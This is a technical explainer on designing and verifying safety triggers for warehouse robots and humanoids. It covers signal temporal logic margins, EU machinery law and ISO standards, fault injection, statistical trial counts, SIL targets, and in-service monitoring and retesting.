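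G( f > 50 → ( G[0,200] f ≤ 150 ∧ F[0,200] f ≤ 30 ) )

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". The brackets give the period in milliseconds, counted from the moment being evaluated. The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". The force f comes from an external gauge because the test also checks the robot's own estimate. T3 trips at 40 N, but the robot's estimate may be 10 N too low, so the formula starts at 50 N.

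A recording either satisfies the formula or breaks it. The robustness value also gives the margin. It is positive if the condition holds and negative if it fails, and engineers build it up from the parts of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f ≤ 150 | 150 − f |
| f > 50 | f − 50 |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| If A, then B | The larger of B's value and minus A's value |
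| At every moment | The smallest value in the period |
| At some moment | The largest value in the period |

Here is an invented recording from the gripper test. After the last reading, the force stays at zero.

| Time after contact | Force | Margin below 150 N | Margin below 30 N | Value of the "if … then" part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 N | 150 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 ms | 50 N | 100 | −20 | 22 |
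| 40 ms | 100 N | 50 | −70 | 22 |
| 60 ms | 128 N | 22 | −98 | 22 |
| 80 ms | 110 N | 40 | −80 | 30 |
| 100 ms | 60 N | 90 | −30 | 30 |
| 120 ms | 15 N | 135 | 15 | 35 |
| 140 ms | 0 N | 150 | 30 | 50 |

At 40 ms, for example, the force is 100 N, so the "if" part holds by a margin of 50 N. Over the next 200 ms, the smallest margin below 150 N is 22 N, and the largest margin below 30 N is 30 N. Both conditions must hold, so the "then" part takes the smaller value, 22 N. The robustness at 40 ms is the larger of 22 N and −50 N, the negated margin of the "if" part, so it is 22 N. No other moment gives a lower value, so the robustness of the whole run is also 22 N.

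If the arm had kept moving at 250 mm/s for another 10 ms, the peak force would have been 25 N higher, at 153 N, and the robustness would have been −3 N. A tester who recorded only "pass" would not know that the arm was within 10 ms of failing. At this speed the force can rise by 50 N in 20 ms, so a real test needs a reading about every millisecond to catch the peak.

All the terms in this formula are in newtons. If a formula mixes distances and speeds, engineers have to put them on a common scale before comparing the margins.

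An arm that never moves also satisfies the formula, with a robustness of 50 N. The specification therefore needs a second formula that limits false trips, such as G( trip → f ≥ 30 ), where "trip" is true at the moment T3 fires. The limit is 30 N because the robot's estimate may also be 10 N too high.

### Who may reset the robot, and from where

A reset clears the trip, and a restart sets the robot moving again. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules for both and applies from 20 January 2027. After any stop, a machine may normally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. T1 relies on an exception that lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

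Automatic restart is risky when the reading can return to normal before the person is safe. In the T3 recording, the force returns to zero after 140 ms, when the hand is probably still between the gripper and the shelf. A robot that resumed its task then would trap the hand again. T1's reading is better evidence that the person is safe, because the scanner covers the area the base is about to enter.

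The regulation also generally requires start controls to be outside the danger zone. From the controls, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is inside, or the control system must prevent a start while anyone is. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out or prevent the start. A reset button on the gripper would put the worker's hand where an injury is expected under T3, so the button should be out of the arm's reach but within sight of the shelf.

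A remote supervisor may start or stop an autonomous mobile machine, or move it to a safe position, only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The sheet is stricter for T3 because a camera might not show trapped fingers.

Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, and the return of power or a network connection must not start it unexpectedly. T4 therefore keeps the robot still when messages resume. The sheet could also limit repeated resets, for example by requiring a technician after three T3 trips in an hour. Otherwise, workers may get used to pressing the reset button without checking the shelf.

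### Which standard covers which robot

The warehouse robot falls under two standards because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, according to BSI, the British standards body. T2 and T3 therefore fall mainly under ISO 10218:2025, and T1 under ISO 3691-4.

ISO 10218:2025 is in force, and national standards bodies in Europe must withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027. The table in CEN's 2025 edition that matches its clauses to EU law refers to the old Machinery Directive, which the new regulation replaces. Manufacturers who use that table should check separately for requirements the regulation added.

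Neither standard covers how a humanoid moves around a factory. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover this for robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028.

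According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The finished standard may therefore leave much of the choice of trip limits to the engineer. The draft excludes robots used outside industrial workplaces and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. A second part will cover applications.

Until then, manufacturers can borrow requirements from other standards but must document which ones they adopt, according to *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a guide to humanoid safety from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA. The institute also measured collisions with a 35 kg Unitree G1, which had no certified safety functions. When the robot walked into a force gauge at about 1 m/s, the peak force averaged 530 N at its belly and 420 N at its knee. A downward swing of its hand produced about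 190 N at normal speed and about 500 N when the swing took half as long. For contact without lasting clamping, the guide gives pain thresholds from ISO 10218-2 of 220 N for a person's abdomen and 440 N for the thigh. A contact trigger like T3 may therefore work for slow arm movements, but a walking humanoid also needs a trigger that acts before contact.

ISO 13482, from 2014, is the current standard for robots in homes, shops and other non-industrial places. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, adds information on functional safety and sets requirements based on the conditions of physical contact. The final draft reached the approval stage on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

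*Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three cases that ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A neural network that detects people for T1 falls under the first case. The second applies if a learned policy drives the robot and T1 to T4 use fixed rules.

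ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the part with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Agility Robotics, which contributes to the specification, wants developers to measure the performance of such AI and keep monitoring it after deployment, since it can drift.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

Standards are voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU. Several of its requirements directly affect the sheet.

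| Requirement | Where it belongs on the sheet |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning | Trip limit |
| Protective devices stay fully effective or give a stop command | Behaviour on sensor loss |
| Autonomous mobile machines work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment | T1 |
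| Remote-controlled mobile machines stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time | A trigger like T4, on the link to the remote control |
| Self-evolving machines stay within their defined task and movement space | The lane trigger |
| Machines can log interventions and safety-software versions for five years. Self-evolving machines can also keep data on software-based safety decisions for one year | Records of trips, resets and changed limits |

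The regulation also requires that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation, and that no moving part fall. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails would have difficulty meeting this requirement. The regulation allows for objectives that current technology may not be able to meet, but manufacturers must still come as close as possible. The low-battery trigger described earlier would be one way to do so.

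A third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. If such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. A learned driving policy does not need this assessment merely because it learns, provided that it performs no safety function and triggers such as T1 to T4 use fixed rules.

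The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person detector that learned from data once and no longer changes. A manufacturer who plans to use one should ask an assessment body early, because the answer affects the cost and timing of approval.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

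Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers. The timetable alone does not weaken protection, since the AI Act's requirements for such products would also have started on 2 August 2028. Workers would lose protection if the Commission's new requirements were weaker or came late. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but delays in preparing those standards are one reason the EU gives for postponing the AI Act's rules.

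## Testing that the trigger fires in time

The tests in a specification can only check the trigger against what its designers thought to write down. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that discusses the safety standard IEC 61508-3, points out that software's intended behavior always stays partly informal, and engineers capture it in the requirements only as far as they can. A robot can therefore pass every test in its specification and still hurt someone in a way the specification doesn't cover.

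Suppose a humanoid should kneel when its trunk tilts by more than 15 degrees. For the acceptance test, a technician hangs the robot from a hoist, tips it to 16 degrees and checks that the command to kneel goes out. Showing that the trigger protects anyone means answering three questions:

- Does the trigger fire when its condition holds?
- Does the condition hold when the robot is really losing control?
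- Does the restraint then work?

The hoist test shows only whether the trigger works as specified. A trigger that does still misses a fall in which the knees give way and the trunk stays upright. If the trunk tips in mid-stride, the trigger may send the kneel command on time, but to a robot that cannot kneel from that position.

### Measuring the response time

The response time starts with the physical event, so the tester needs a clock outside the robot. The robot's own log starts when a reading reaches the software, so it leaves out the time the sensor took to produce that reading. A camera that films both the event and the robot at 240 frames a second can show when the response time starts and ends, each to within about 4 ms.

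The tester should also release the target at random times, because the trigger's delay depends on when the target appears between scans. The warehouse robot's separation trigger, T1, needs two scans, 30 ms apart, that show an object inside its limit. It has both readings after about 30 ms if the target appears just before a scan, but after almost 60 ms if the target appears just after one. A test rig that always released the target just before a scan would understate the longest delay by almost a third of the 100 ms that the sheet allows for reacting.

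The trials should cover conditions that make the robot take longer to stop, such as the heaviest load, worn brakes, a low battery or a busy computer. A humanoid also needs trials that begin at every phase of its step. The longest stopping time, not the average, should be within the budget. A robot that stops in 430 ms on average but once takes 520 ms does not meet a 500 ms budget.

Even the longest of a few measured stopping times is a weak upper bound. After ten trials under the same conditions, the next one has a 1-in-11 chance of being the slowest yet. With 59 trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of stops are no slower than the slowest one measured. Raising the share of stops to 99 percent at the same confidence takes 299 trials. If the designer knows the longest possible delay of each component, adding them up gives a second estimate of the longest stopping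 time, and the specification should use the larger of the two.

### Injecting faults

The next step is to introduce faults deliberately and check that the trigger still fires, or that the robot detects that the trigger can no longer fire.

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last reading with a new time stamp | A comparison with a second sensor trips the restraint |
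| Delayed messages | Hold each message back, a little longer each time | The restraint trips once the data are too old |
| Stuck joint | Lock one joint while the robot is moving | The trigger selects a restraint that works without that joint |
| Slow drift | Add a small error that grows over minutes | The robot trips before the error uses up its allowance |
| Crashed program | Kill the program that runs the safety check | The watchdog trips the restraint |

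The new time stamp in the first row makes the test harder to pass, because a check on the data's age would otherwise catch the old data. Delays just short of the age limit are the most revealing. If the robot rejects data older than 100 ms, a constant delay of 90 ms raises no alarm, but a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s get another 23 cm closer during those 90 ms. The tester should repeat the response-time measurement with this delay in place.

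Many robots run on ROS, a software framework in which separate programs exchange messages. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a way to inject faults without altering the robot's other programs. An extra program sits between a sensor and the programs that use it, and corrupts, drops or delays the messages. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) uses the same idea to add noise to a laser scanner in steps, and the robot's estimate of its position got worse with each increase. Raising the noise in steps shows how much the trigger tolerates, which a single pass-or-fail test does not. Software injection bypasses the plugs and cables, so the tester should also unplug a sensor and cover a lens.

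*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a simulator for household robots with a list of 19 faults, each marked as instant or gradual. The list is a useful checklist, though FailBench so far supports only some of the faults, including joint shutdown, sensor noise and drift. The simulator changes the simulated motors and joints themselves, so an arm with a disabled shoulder falls under gravity. It also records where the arm lands and how hard.

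A fault that is harmless at one moment can be dangerous the next. Nguyen and colleagues score each moment by the chance that a failure would harm something nearby, multiplied by the severity of that harm. The score rises when a robot carrying hot water passes close to a person. Testers can use this score to decide when to inject a fault, instead of always injecting it while the robot is idle.

### Provoking a loss of control

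Answering the second question requires robots that actually lose control. Simulation can supply thousands of falls. For physical trials, the team can push the robot, slide a slippery plate under its foot or give it an unexpectedly heavy load, with padding on the floor and nobody within reach. A line from a hoist can catch a humanoid before it hits the ground. The line is left slack because a tight one would steady the robot and change the fall under test.

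Someone then has to mark the onset in each trial without using the trigger's own output. If the team defined onset as a tilt of 15 degrees and the trigger fired at 15 degrees, the trigger would score perfectly and the test would prove nothing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies a rule, which the assessor writes down beforehand, that intervening is correct only if carrying on would have broken a stated safety condition.

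As in the hardware trials with Digit, a restraint that works hides whether the robot needed it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, got round the problem with a simulated car:

1. They let the car drive without its safety monitor until it crashed or arrived, and recorded every action.
2. They replayed each drive exactly, with the monitor logging its alerts but not braking.
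3. They fixed the latest useful moment for an alert at 2 s before the crash, from the car's top speed, reaction time and braking distance.
4. From that moment on, they let the monitor brake, and noted whether the car still crashed.

If the monitor had been free to brake throughout, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would have credited the monitor for a lucky result. However, false alarms could not cause accidents in this method, whereas hard braking on a real road can get a car hit from behind. Because the limit is fixed at 2 s, the method also counts every earlier alert as false, even if the monitor had correctly detected the danger sooner.

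For a physical robot, the team can run some trials with the trigger silent, to see when the robot falls, and others with the restraint active. The team can then report the distribution of trip time minus onset time, including missed trips. As an invented example, suppose a humanoid takes 700 ms to kneel and must be down within 1,000 ms of onset. A trip more than 300 ms after onset is then too late.

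| Trip time minus onset | Trials |
|---|---|
| Before onset | 12 |
| 0 to 100 ms | 96 |
| 101 to 200 ms | 141 |
| 201 to 300 ms | 39 |
| 301 to 500 ms | 8 |
| No trip | 4 |

The trigger fired too late in 8 of 300 trials and never fired in 4, so it missed 12 trials, or 4 percent. Counting the late trips as detections would give a detection rate of 98.7 percent. An average delay would not show the miss rate, because it leaves out the 4 trials with no trip. Another 12 trips came before onset and should be checked separately, because the trigger may have fired by chance just before the robot got into trouble.

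The answers to the third question need their own column in the results, because a robot that fails to kneel can still fall on someone even if the trigger fired in time.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Most random simulations cover easy cases. Falsification instead searches for a run that breaks a stated requirement, using the robustness value from signal temporal logic to measure how close each run came to breaking it. The engineer lists what can vary, such as speed, load and delay, and simulates a batch of runs. The search program then tries new values close to those that gave the lowest robustness, and repeats this until the robustness turns negative, which means the run broke the requirement, or time runs out.

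In the earlier gripper test, another 10 ms of movement would have turned a pass into a failure, so such a search would show the engineer which delay has to be ruled out. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed the conditions that cause one.

The search doesn't give a failure rate either. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explain that a rate also requires the operational profile (how often each situation arises in use). They cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these and make the robot hardly any safer, while missing one that causes a failure every five years.

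Rare-event sampling estimates how often the trigger misses a fall. In its simplest form, importance sampling, the engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose every run includes one fall, one run in 1,000 crosses a wet patch, and the trigger misses 10 percent of the falls in those runs and none in the others. The true miss rate is then 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no misses. If half of the 1,000 simulations cross a wet patch instead, about 50 end in a miss. Wet patches are 500 times as common in these simulations as in use, so each miss counts as only 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of a miss. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 misses in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

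The estimated miss rate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of wet patches. If one run in 100 crosses a wet patch, the real miss rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

Both methods also inherit the simulator's errors. A search can exploit a flaw in the simulated physics and report failures that could never happen. It is worse if the simulator hides real failures. For example, if the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, no search will find the high-grip falls that the stoppability monitor handled badly. Zhao and colleagues report that there is still no rigorous way to measure how faithful a simulator is and translate that into risk. The practical check is to repeat the worst simulated cases on the real robot, along with some physical trials chosen without the simulator. If the real robot fails in a way the simulator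 never produced, the team has to correct the simulator and run the search again.

### How many trials are enough

If a trigger misses a share p of events, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials without a miss to bring this probability down to 5 percent, which is roughly 3/p trials. A single miss considerably raises the number of trials needed.

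| Misses observed | Trials needed to support a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

In the kneeling example, 12 misses in 300 trials support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6.4 percent. If each physical trial takes ten minutes, 300 trials take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, and the robot may not survive that many falls.

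If the team changes the trigger after a miss, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different trigger. The results also apply only to the kind of event tested, so 300 pushes from the front are no evidence about pushes from the side. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, someone can check the claim that a trigger "misses fewer than 1 percent of forward falls on dry concrete, with software version 5.2."

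Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure on one test makes a failure on the next more likely. If x is the overall miss rate and λ is the chance that one miss follows another, then

P(no misses in n trials) = (1 − x) · [ 1 − (1 − λ)·x ÷ (1 − x) ]ⁿ⁻¹

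The table applies this to a trigger that really misses 1 percent of events.

| Chance that one miss follows another | Chance of passing 299 trials | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | About 590 |
| 90% | 73% | About 2,960 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

Misses cluster when the trials resemble each other, for example when a tester pushes the robot 300 times from the same spot on the same afternoon. If the trigger fires in time on the first push, it will probably do so on the rest, so the later trials add little evidence. Changing the floor, load, posture and direction between trials is more useful than adding repeats.

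### From trials to failures per hour

To show from operation alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a trigger meets the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a team would need about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or four months for a thousand robots running around the clock on unchanged software. Hours in which the trigger was never needed are also weak evidence, because a broken trigger would not have caused an accident in them.

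Testing can be much quicker if events that need the trigger are rare. Suppose people step through a light curtain towards a moving robot once a month, or every 730 hours. A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour then allows the trigger to miss 0.073 percent of these events, and about 4,100 independent trials without a miss would support that. At one trial a minute, this takes 68 hours. The trials don't cover hardware that breaks later, and 4,100 would be too few if people stepped through every day.

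This shortcut becomes impractical as the target gets stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft-style requirements, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. By its calculation, a single test system would take more than a million years to show its first failure, and 10,000 systems tested in parallel would still take 114 years. Even a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour needs more than 100 million hours of testing. The paper classifies 10⁻⁶ per hour as only "moderate" reliability, which a large fleet could in principle demonstrate.

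They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults cut failures from 98 percent of inputs to fewer than one in 1,000. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and let the versions vote. With three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour if the failures are independent. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would allow. Showing that errors almost never coincide takes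 as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring it, arguing that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

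Evidence from the design can partly make up for the limits of testing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend building a system so that formal proof is feasible and only a few interacting parts enter the reliability calculation. A rule such as "stop if the measured speed is above 196 mm/s" is simple enough for engineers to prove that the program sends the stop command whenever the measured speed exceeds the limit. They can then calculate a failure rate for the electronics from component data and the coverage of the self-tests. Neither the proof nor the failure rate shows that the speed measurement is right or that the brakes hold, so engineers can focus the physical tests on those.

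*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends combining the methods in this way because a proof may rest on a simplified model of the robot, while physical tests are realistic but can never cover everything. Engineers cannot prove that a neural network detects people correctly, because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a person. Design evidence may also justify some confidence before testing starts, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that for the strictest targets, this evidence would have to support very strong beliefs.

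### Does 99 percent detection satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues base their SIL 2 claim on the stoppability monitor detecting more than 99 percent of unsafe states. The 99 percent figure probably comes from the IEC 61508 scale for functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 allows a function to fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. For functions needed more often, the hourly limit applies.

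The monitor's 99.38 percent (the paper's text gives 99.73) is the share of unsafe instants in simulated runs that it classified correctly. It doesn't measure how many dangerous episodes the monitor catches or whether it catches them in time. Suppose 100 dangerous episodes contain 100 unsafe instants each. The monitor then misses 62 of the 10,000 instants. If it misses the first instant in each of 62 episodes, it catches every episode but is one reading late in those 62. If all 62 misses fall in one episode, it might not catch that episode until too late. Both cases give the same accuracy but put different numbers of people in danger.

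Converting the figure to an hourly rate requires knowing how often someone needs a stop. Suppose someone needs one once an hour, at a random moment, and the robot is in an unsafe state 30 percent of the time, as in the simulated task. The monitor would wrongly approve a stop 0.3 × 0.0062 = 0.0019 times an hour, about 1,900 times the SIL 2 limit. To stay within the limit at the same accuracy, a stop command could coincide with an unsafe state at most once every 6,200 hours. This comparison is as rough as the earlier one for the forklift, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

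The test states are not independent either, because the team sampled them every ten steps along the same runs. Thousands of states may therefore represent a few dozen separate events. Even with no misses, the five test runs from the real robot would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 45 percent per run.

A SIL also applies to the whole safety function, from the sensors to the completed stop. If the monitor responds correctly to 99.4 percent of demands and the fallback controller succeeds in 98 percent of those cases, the function works for 97.4 percent of demands. The rating also covers how the manufacturer developed the software and whether the hardware tolerates faults, which accuracy figures don't measure.

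The monitor may still be useful. In a better test, the team would fix the threshold first, then record at least 299 new and varied runs, command one stop at a random moment in each, and count each run once. If none ended in an unsafe stop, the results would support a failure rate below 1 percent per demand for that task and floor.

### Testing in service

Before a new trigger controls anything, it can run silently on working robots while the existing safeguards stay on. It logs each time it would have tripped, and the robot carries on. This is the easiest way to measure false trips, because the recording shows what happened next. If 300 hours pass without a false trip, the team can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per 100 hours. Silent running rarely includes enough real losses of control to measure missed trips, and it does not test the restraint itself.

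After that, the operator can switch the trigger on in a few robots and add more as the evidence grows. Trips then become harder to judge because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The log therefore has to hold enough data from before each trip to reconstruct what the robot would have done without braking. It has to include the sensor readings, trigger output, operating mode and software version for each decision, all timestamped by the same clock. In a large US trial of collision warnings for cars, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video so analysts could later sort the alerts into valid, false and missed.

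The log should always record whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, a monitor makes a single mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who accounts for the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the same confidence, while one who ignores it needs only about a thousandth as many. The numbers depend on the calculation's assumptions, but ignoring the type of mistake made the monitor look better than the evidence justified.

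The log should also include near misses, such as when the trigger fired with less than 50 ms to spare or a person intervened before it fired. Near misses are more common than accidents, and a rise in their number can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Some faults stay hidden until somebody tests for them, so the trigger needs periodic proof tests of the whole chain, from a real object in front of the sensor to a robot at standstill. If a hidden dangerous fault arises at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the only test is once a year, the trigger is out of action on average 0.44 percent of the time. A monthly test cuts that to 0.04 percent. The technician should record the measured stopping time, not just a pass or fail. If the warehouse robot's braking time rises from 340 to 390 ms over three tests, it still meets its 400 ms limit, but its brakes need attention. If the trigger fails a proof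 test, the operator should review the log back to the last passed test, because the robot may have been unprotected since then.

Finally, the trigger needs new tests after every update to the robot's software, even if nobody has touched the trigger. Terrosi and colleagues tested one unchanged safety monitor with successive versions of a neural network that drove a simulated car. This is how two of the versions compared:

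| Traffic | Driving network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Earlier version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Later version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The later network was the better driver, but in heavy traffic the car with the monitor crashed 18 percent more often than with the earlier network. The later network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Anyone who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic levels. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real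 product, and the researchers present the result as proof that this can happen, not as a sign of how often it does.

A library of recorded failures makes retesting easier, because the team can replay them after each update and check that the trigger still catches them. But the recordings come from the old policy, and the updated one may lose control in new ways, so the team also has to provoke new failures with it.
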